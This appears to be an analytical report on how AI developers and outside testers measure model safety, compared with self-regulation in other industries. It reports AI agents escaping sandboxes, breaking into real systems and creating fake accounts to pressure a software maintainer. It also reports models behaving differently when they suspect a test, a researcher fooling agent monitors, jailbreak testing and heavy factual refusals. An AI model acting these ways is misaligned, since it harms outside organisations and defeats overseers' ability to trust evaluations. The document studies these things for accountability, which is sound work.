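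The longer official series is the better guide to timing, and it casts doubt on the strongest claims against the deal. But it doesn't show that the deal succeeded, because intake in 2018/19 was still 40% above the recommended maximum. Government targets and threats may have caused the early fall, but a public awareness campaign ran in the same years, and companies may have made the easiest cuts first. Outsiders could at least argue about the result using measurements that didn't come from the companies. The companies' own progress reports would not have shown that intake had stopped falling.

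### Where the reviews agree and where they don't

Reviews in different fields find that a scheme's own targets are a poor guide to its effect. The schemes the RSPB reviewed did worse on the ambition of their targets than on meeting them, and food companies kept promises that did not affect most unhealthy advertising. Limited coverage was also a problem in both the RSPB's sample and food advertising.

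Poor evidence is just as common. The RSPB could not determine the effects of most schemes it reviewed, and fewer than half of the certification studies used credible methods. Many schemes never set a baseline or collected data that outsiders could use. These gaps are a reason to be cautious about both the negative and the positive findings.

The reviews are less consistent about what makes a scheme work. The RSPB found that 34% of schemes backed by other regulations, financial incentives or a threat of regulation had no low scores on any measure it could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. It calls this result only indicative, because the rest include schemes for which it had no information about such pressure. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* also says that a threat of regulation can motivate firms, but suggests that monitoring without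 an explicit threat may improve outcomes more. Both could be right if firms treat close monitoring as a sign that regulation may follow. American game shops, for example, improved while the FTC kept sending undercover shoppers.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee success either. Across the RSPB's whole sample, schemes that the government had helped to design or run scored an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for those run by industry alone. Among British schemes the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier European project, cited by the RSPB, studied twelve voluntary agreements in six countries and found mixed results. Officials can negotiate weak targets, especially when they depend on the industry to tell them what is achievable.

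## How AI developers grade models against their own policies

AI developers grade their products against their own rules, as did the food companies that wrote their own nutrition criteria. How they do the grading affects how much readers can learn from the scores.

### Who writes the questions and plays the user

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, with a margin of 0.16 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it graded, but if the margins are standard 95% confidence intervals and the answers are independent, they imply about 3,600 answers for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. The margins cover only chance, so they don't account for a grader that consistently overlooks the same kind of violation, and grading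 more answers wouldn't correct that error.

A model could get a 100% harmless response rate by refusing every request, so Anthropic also sends it acceptable requests on sensitive subjects in the same 16 policy areas and counts how many it refuses. Fable 5.1 refused none of these without a system prompt and 0.34% on the consumer website, where its harmless response rate was 99.53%. The two rates together are harder to game than either alone, because the easiest way to improve one makes the other worse.

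Single requests are a fairly easy test. To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. In the child safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 84% of the longer conversations. With the consumer website's system prompt, both figures were close to 100%.

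Some of the failures may have done little harm. In some conversations, the user offered an academic or protective pretext and the model gave details of how abusers groom children, which Anthropic says are already available in child-protection literature. Still, a business that builds on the model without a similar system prompt shouldn't rely on the consumer figures.

Samples of long conversations can be small. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. A score of 90% on 160 independent conversations would have a margin of error of about 5 points. But conversations from the same scenario are probably similar, and if they were practically identical, the margin would be closer to 15 points.

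Using Claude to play the user lets Anthropic run far more conversations than people could, but the test may miss tactics that wouldn't occur to Claude. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. If related models share a blind spot, the simulated user may never probe it, and a grader from the same family may not notice it.

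### Comparing versions and companies

Anthropic publishes new scores for older models when it updates a test, so comparisons within one card are reasonably fair, but comparisons between cards are riskier. For example, Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions developed by outside organisations. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic is probably right that the differences aren't meaningful, but a reader who saw only one set of scores could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model knew more.

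OpenAI's scores have varied more. *GPT 5.5*, another of Mowshowitz's reviews, reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 97.1% on one of OpenAI's policy tests, GPT-5.4-Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%. Failures rose from about 2 per 1,000 answers with GPT-5.4-Thinking to 37 with GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test and says that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it measured. Without that explanation, outsiders can see that the newer model did worse but not how much harm the extra failures could do.

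Scores from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company uses its own policy, prompts and grader. Suppose model X scores 98% on its developer's test and model Y scores 95% on its own developer's test. Y could still be better on both tests despite its lower score, if Y would score 99% on X's test and X would score 90% on Y's. Finding this out would require running both models on the same test.

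### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that is supposed to block access to the internet and other people's data unless someone grants it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

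The drop from 39% is almost certainly not due to chance, since even 50 scenarios per model would be enough to establish it. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means little, because distinguishing two rates that close would take about 60,000 scenarios per model.

The figures appear to come from Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* on Anthropic's safeguards blog. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that has a weakness, and places something useful for the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

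The 3.1% therefore probably counts what the model did with things it found outside the sandbox, not how often it got out. However, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the result as a lower tendency to escape sandboxes. If Anthropic had publicised how often recent models reached outside the sandbox, the headline figure would have been about 20% to 33%.

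Both measures are defensible. An agent that looks around outside a leaky sandbox usually does less harm than one that uses a password it finds there. But getting out gives an agent access to the public internet or private data, so someone deciding how securely to confine the model would want the higher figure.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 a worse overall risk rating than Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.2 did far better on the sandbox test. In the Mythos 5 card, which it corrected in June, Anthropic (2026) rated alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's misaligned behaviour, as "very low". It rated the same risk from Mythos 5.2 one step higher, as "low". The main reason for the difference is that Anthropic had raised its rating in August, after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani call Siren a new evaluation,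 so Anthropic probably did not have the 39% figure when it rated Mythos 5.

Anthropic's ratings give a good reason not to treat a developer's rating as a measurement. The June rating seems to have been too optimistic because Anthropic did not yet know about some of its models' behaviour. The later rating is worse partly because Anthropic knew more, so the newer model was not necessarily more dangerous.

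The improved sandbox score may also overstate how much safer newer models are if they more often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little information about how this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

### How Anthropic reaches a rating

The rating comes from a long argument rather than a formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that Anthropic's safeguards are likely, or at least somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm in several of the remaining cases.

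Outsiders can dispute each claim, which is an advantage over a bare score. But they can't recalculate the rating, because words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" don't combine into a number. For example, the summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5 card described alignment risk as "low", while a later section called it "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" in June, but readers had no figure they could use to check which rating was right.

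### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic sets the capability thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and decides whether a model has crossed them, though outside experts contribute evidence. One threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

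Anthropic publishes no pass mark for its harmless response rate, but some of its tests of dangerous capabilities have one. The results for Mythos 5.1 show how much a pass mark still leaves to judgement.

| Test or threshold | Mark that would cause concern | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | May cross CB-1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 | May cross CB-1 |
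| Evading DNA screening | All 10 pathogens for "low concern" | 1 of 10 | Not reliably successful |
| Developing new weapons (CB-2) | Replacing scarce experts, with no single score | Weak judgement and few new ideas | Not crossed |
| Covert influence campaigns | A range of scores linked to "Tier 2" | Within the range, for a variant without safeguards | Inconclusive |
| Automating AI research | AI doubling the pace of progress for a sustained period, or nearly replacing researchers | Neither observed | Not crossed |

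Anthropic accepted the warning from the two virology tests and treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It had already treated earlier models this way and had the corresponding safeguards in place, so accepting the result probably added little burden.

The influence campaign result is more troubling. Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test used simulated people instead of real ones and seemed saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to separate them well. Both objections are fair, but they would apply to any high score on this test, so Anthropic can take reassurance from a low score but can't treat a high one as a warning. Anthropic would need a better test, perhaps with human participants, before it could rule the danger in or out.

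Outside evidence doesn't necessarily settle these questions either. Three chemistry experts used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how much Mythos 5.1 could help with weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had graders estimate how long people without the model would need to reproduce teams' work in a biology exercise. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but doubts this method would identify in advance the model that does.

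Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about how much AI is speeding up its research. In its September cards, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress because of AI. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

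The two sides may be measuring slightly different things, since a researcher can do a task twice as fast without the whole company progressing twice as fast. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, in a summary that Anthropic had a chance to edit. But when the best estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, the decision depends heavily on definitions, which are chosen by the company with the most to lose from crossing the threshold.

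### How the rules have changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 puts less weight on whether a model has passed or failed a particular threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card. Anthropic also began to publish regular risk reports covering all its models. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the policy later reached version 3.4, and describes the rewrite as replacing thresholds for each kind of danger with a safety roadmap. That description is slightly overstated, because Anthropic still tested its September models against the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds.

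By August, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons. Its August risk report lists changes to how the company reviews these reports and what it redacts from them.

Anthropic says its assessments must evolve as models become more capable and new evidence emerges, which is often a good reason to change them. For instance, Anthropic plans to retire its test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening. The automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so keeping the test for consistency would be a mistake. Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.6 card describes a wider problem: models had saturated many of the formal tests, and Anthropic was relying more on judgement.

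But a developer with bad motives would also revise a threshold as its models approached it, and could give the same reason. The car industry's experience with old and new emissions tests suggests that readers could tell the difference if developers reported at least one model against both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic did something like this when it published scores from both versions of the virology test.

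If a developer changes its framework several times a year, outsiders also find it harder to check whether it kept its promises. Van Koten's work on self-regulation suggests this check is valuable. A public record of each promise, with the date and reason for every change, would make the check much easier.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Anthropic's practices may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and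 safety.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, with the number per commitment ranging from two for rewarding people who report flaws to seven for public reporting. They then looked for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for a question only if those documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%, or about 16 out of 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, and all scored at least 60%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, and on five of the eight, at least one scored zero.

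The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Together, the 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, an average score of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points, and the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

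The scores measure how much each company demonstrated in public, which sets a lower limit on what it did. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of them also did little model development, so promises about protecting weights hardly applied to them.

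High scores need the same caution because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and left out press reports and outside analysis, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. Their questions also cover whether a company reports its safety evaluations, for example, but not whether those evaluations track harm.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because that would require knowing what each company did before signing, or what similar companies did without signing. It does identify the lack of monitoring as a flaw that the commitments shared with many schemes in other industries. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report on each one, for instance six months after a company makes it.

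### What more disclosure can fix

Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders reported on bias and harmful content more rigorously than developers did, but their comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. They included every official model release they selected, however brief its documentation, but mostly limited outside papers to peer-reviewed ones. A peer-reviewed paper on bias will usually treat the subject more thoroughly than a release report that also has to cover coding, mathematics and cost. The comparison is still useful for deciding where to look for evidence on these subjects, but it is weaker evidence on whether developers are unusually careless.

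More disclosure would fill many of the gaps that both studies found, but Rost argues that it works only for some kinds of secrecy. One of his six cases is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the method secret, but the program is simple enough that a statistician could assess it if the maker had to disclose the method. Rost considers the most capable AI models different because they may change their behavior when tested and may take part in their own oversight.

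Anthropic's documents describe several ways Claude takes part in its own oversight. It plays the user in safety tests, searches records for dangerous incidents and reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude. Publishing this is better than hiding it, but Claude's work does little to reassure a reader who doubts Claude's judgement, so people would have to check some of it. Anthropic's policy experts do some of this checking by reading conversations from each area of its harmful request tests and comparing the new model with its predecessor.

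Rost points out that the most capable models also have the weakest oversight institutions, so his cases can't show whether disclosure fails because the models are so capable or because the institutions are weak. If the institutions are the main problem, better ones could make disclosure useful again.

### The developers' case

Developers have strong arguments for doing much of the testing themselves. They can test a model at several stages of training, remove its safeguards to find out what it can do, and examine its internal activity. They also hold records that no outsider could collect. After its models broke into real systems, for example, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests and training runs.

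Developers can also argue that outside standards are immature. For example, an outside organisation, SecureBio, developed the DNA screening test that Anthropic plans to retire because its scores may not reflect whether a design would work. But this is a reason to improve outside standards, not to let each developer write its own indefinitely, since developers' own tests also become saturated.

The third argument is that developers publish results that make them look bad, as Anthropic has done many times. Its Fable 5.1 card reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often going along with instructions to state things it knew to be false. The card also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have been able to reach. The Opus 5.5 card reports that, when acting as an agent, the model refused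 malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases beyond those in the system cards. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations and left out some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check Anthropic's view that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

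These disclosures are evidence against the simplest kind of selective reporting, in which a company publishes only good news, but they can't show how many bad results a developer withheld. Anthropic released the models despite the unfavourable results in their cards, so publishing those results did not prevent a release. A result serious enough to block a profitable product would test its openness much more.

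The incidents of 2026 came closer to being such a test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | Anthropic corrects its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and entered another company's systems | |
| July 24 | Anthropic publishes its card for Opus 5 | Very low for Fable 5, with no new concerns about Opus 5 |
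| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by Claude models | |
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report | Low |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in, from January | Low |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic repeated the "very low" rating in the Opus 5 card six days before it disclosed the break-ins. It may not have known about them when it wrote the card. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began a large review of its old tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It published its findings within days and encouraged other developers to do the same.

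Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in among the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

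The wider search caught all four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is moderately reassuring. A search that caught only half of all serious incidents would have had a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. One that caught 80% would have had about a 41% chance, so the search could still have missed a few others. Anthropic also designed the search knowing what the four incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find than a new kind of incident.

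Anthropic seems to report serious problems when it finds them. But its first search came after another company's disclosure, and it found the fourth incident while preparing records for an outsider. A fifth case became known because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running the test itself. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

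## What outsiders find when they test the same AI models

An outside test can confirm or contradict a developer's figure only if both measure roughly the same thing. Tests of AI models often don't, because outsiders write their own prompts, get less access, or test a different version of the model. Several outside tests from 2025 and 2026 are similar enough to the developers' own tests to compare.

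### Models tested against their makers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models follow such rules. It used each company's own rules and had the company's own model grade the answers, so only the prompts came from outside. A company that does badly on such a test can't easily blame the rules or the grader.

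Ahmed and colleagues took 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts for each. OpenAI's model followed its maker's rules 76% of the time, Anthropic's 82% and Google's 64%. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about a research chatbot called Sparrow, so they were not really commitments about its current products. When models from all three companies graded the answers, the average scores were similar, which suggests that the models did not especially favor their own answers.

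OpenAI later published its own version of this test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o, an older model, and between 80% and 89% for five newer ones. An OpenAI model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

The developer's and outsiders' figures are fairly close, but this may be partly luck. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, while OpenAI used simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice. In one test item, a business has told the model to reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A model that writes three fails, even though this harms nobody.

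An answer that fails a developer's safety rule can be better than one that passes. An OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm required models to give a disclaimer and only generic advice, so graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency.

The Aithos Foundation, which tests how AI systems make decisions, set a harder test in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026). It placed AI agents in ten simulated business situations with email, customer records and other tools, and gave them instructions they couldn't follow without breaking European law. In one, a telecom company's agent handled a routine plan upgrade and had instructions to collect data on the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. AI judges then decided whether each agent had also broken its own maker's usage policy.

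| Who ran the test | Prompts or situations | Grader | Compliance with the maker's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on six of its models | 596 everyday prompts | GPT-5 Thinking | 72–89% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, on OpenAI's model | 920 prompts, chosen for variety | The same model | 76% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, on Anthropic's model | 980 prompts, chosen for variety | The same model | 82% |
| Aithos, on 16 models | Ten business situations | AI judges | 21–98% |

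Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the Aithos test, breaking Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, in line with the low failure rates Anthropic reports for its models. Grok 4.3 did worst, at 79%, and 9 of the 16 models broke their makers' policies in most runs.

Most of these policies prohibit customers from using a model in certain ways but don't promise that the model will refuse such requests. According to Aithos, only OpenAI and Anthropic have made real commitments about their models' behaviour, and their models broke the rules least often. A lawyer checked the judges' verdicts on European law, but Aithos had no comparable way to check those on company policy. One reader objected that the title could mislead people because the agents were following a customer's instructions rather than breaking the law on their own initiative.

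### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public developer interface. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Each company reported some results that favored the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at obeying a business's instructions when a user tried to override them, while its own o3 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than one of the Claude models, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI says Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own internal findings.

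In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. In one item, a landlord who wanted to keep out families with babies, old people and disabled people asked how to hide this from applicants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge everyone by the same financial criteria and obey fair housing law, but the grader marked this as a failure.

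Suppose a blunt model and a tactful model each give a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the grader catches every one. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of the blunt model's acceptable answers and 4% of the tactful model's, it will report failure rates of about 3% and 6%. The tactful model will look twice as dangerous, though both are equally safe. OpenAI's headline score made such errors matter more because it covered only the most harmful tenth of attempts, where an acceptable answer wrongly marked as harmful is likely to land.

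In tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more facts. Which company's models did better depends on how many refusals a user would accept to avoid one false answer. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise, partly because its staff knew their own models much better than Anthropic's.

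### A dispute over wrong answers about voting

In the autumn of 2026, the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

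McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), includes Anthropic's objection that part of the test used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, since its own tests show that Claude can behave differently on the consumer website, but it applies only to Claude. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other six were wrong or out of date about 11% of the time, so most of the overall finding would hold even if Anthropic were completely right.

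This dispute should be easier to settle than most, because election offices publish the correct answers. Someone could ask both versions of Claude the same questions on the same day and publish both sets of answers. If the website version were wrong only one time in ten, asking each version about 50 questions would usually reveal the difference.

However, a new test would no longer show what voters saw in October, because companies change their products often, and Microsoft said it had already improved Copilot's answers about elections. Only a dated record of what each chatbot said on its public website could show what voters saw.

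In an earlier election test described in the Las Vegas Sun, experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces, and Meta objected that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. Results may depend on the user as well as the interface. Researchers at MIT told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy on elections (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

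### What reviewers could see

Some outsiders review a developer's evidence instead of running their own tests. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

METR found Anthropic's reasoning less convincing. It was uncertain about the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise those tests. It also criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small survey of its employees to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR thought there might be other misaligned behaviour that nobody had detected.

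For this review, Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages that it withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal critique. It also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR judged that publishing the five passages would not have taught the public much, but Anthropic's answers did affect METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR worried less about such tasks after Anthropic explained the results, although the scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks.

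Anthropic had published a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

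Access has varied widely between reviews. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes.

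Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover an incident that the developer missed or left out.

### Incidents as another measurement

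A developer's rating is partly a prediction, and events in 2026 tested it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

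Anthropic's four cases all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These incidents don't directly refute a rating of "very low" for catastrophic risk, since none was a catastrophe, but they show how little the people making and reviewing that rating knew. The January break-in, which Anthropic did not find until August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed that model's risk report in March, it said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As far as anyone knew, there had been no major incident in public use,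 but a serious one had already happened in testing.

METR's wider study, published in May, gave a better idea of what was coming. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to finish it. Some broke out of sandboxes or used security flaws to reach the internet. METR drew on incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to standard tests of whether models tend to misbehave. A collection of past incidents therefore seems to have been a better guide than the overall ratings, though this is only one comparison.

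The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took place in July. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

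Developers and outside testers can report enormously different rates of such behaviour. Anthropic found three break-ins in its first search, roughly one per 47,000 transcripts, while AISI found 9 cases in 43 runs, about one in five. With so few runs, the true rate under AISI's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

The two figures probably differ because AISI gave the model open access to the internet, tested an unusually aggressive model and counted a wider range of actions. Both figures can be correct, but a business can't learn from either how often an agent will do something similar in its own office.

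Counts of misbehaviour also depend on how well testers search for it. AISI treats its figures for cheating in its tests as lower bounds because the automatic monitor may miss cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model cheated by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Outside testers therefore need supervision too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the July incident, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

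### Models that recognise a test

AI models can work out that they are probably being tested without being programmed to do so, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had programmed to recognise the official emissions test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

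Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, which doesn't conflict with AISI's because the two measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice. By Anthropic's measure, the share has risen from 32% for Opus 5, as cheema notes. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

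If a model recognises a share *a* of test situations, misbehaves at rate *q* when it recognises them and at rate *r* when it doesn't, then

measured misbehaviour = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of the developer's test runs, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%. An outside tester whose tests are equally easy to recognise will also measure 0.4%, but in real use where the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate will be 10%, which is 25 times higher.

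A model may notice that it could be in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic's guidelines ask of Claude. To find out whether it does, testers have to compare its behaviour in situations it recognises as tests with its behaviour in similar situations it doesn't. A recognition rate of 96% is close to the worst case for this comparison, because a thousand runs would include only about 40 that the model didn't recognise.

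Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

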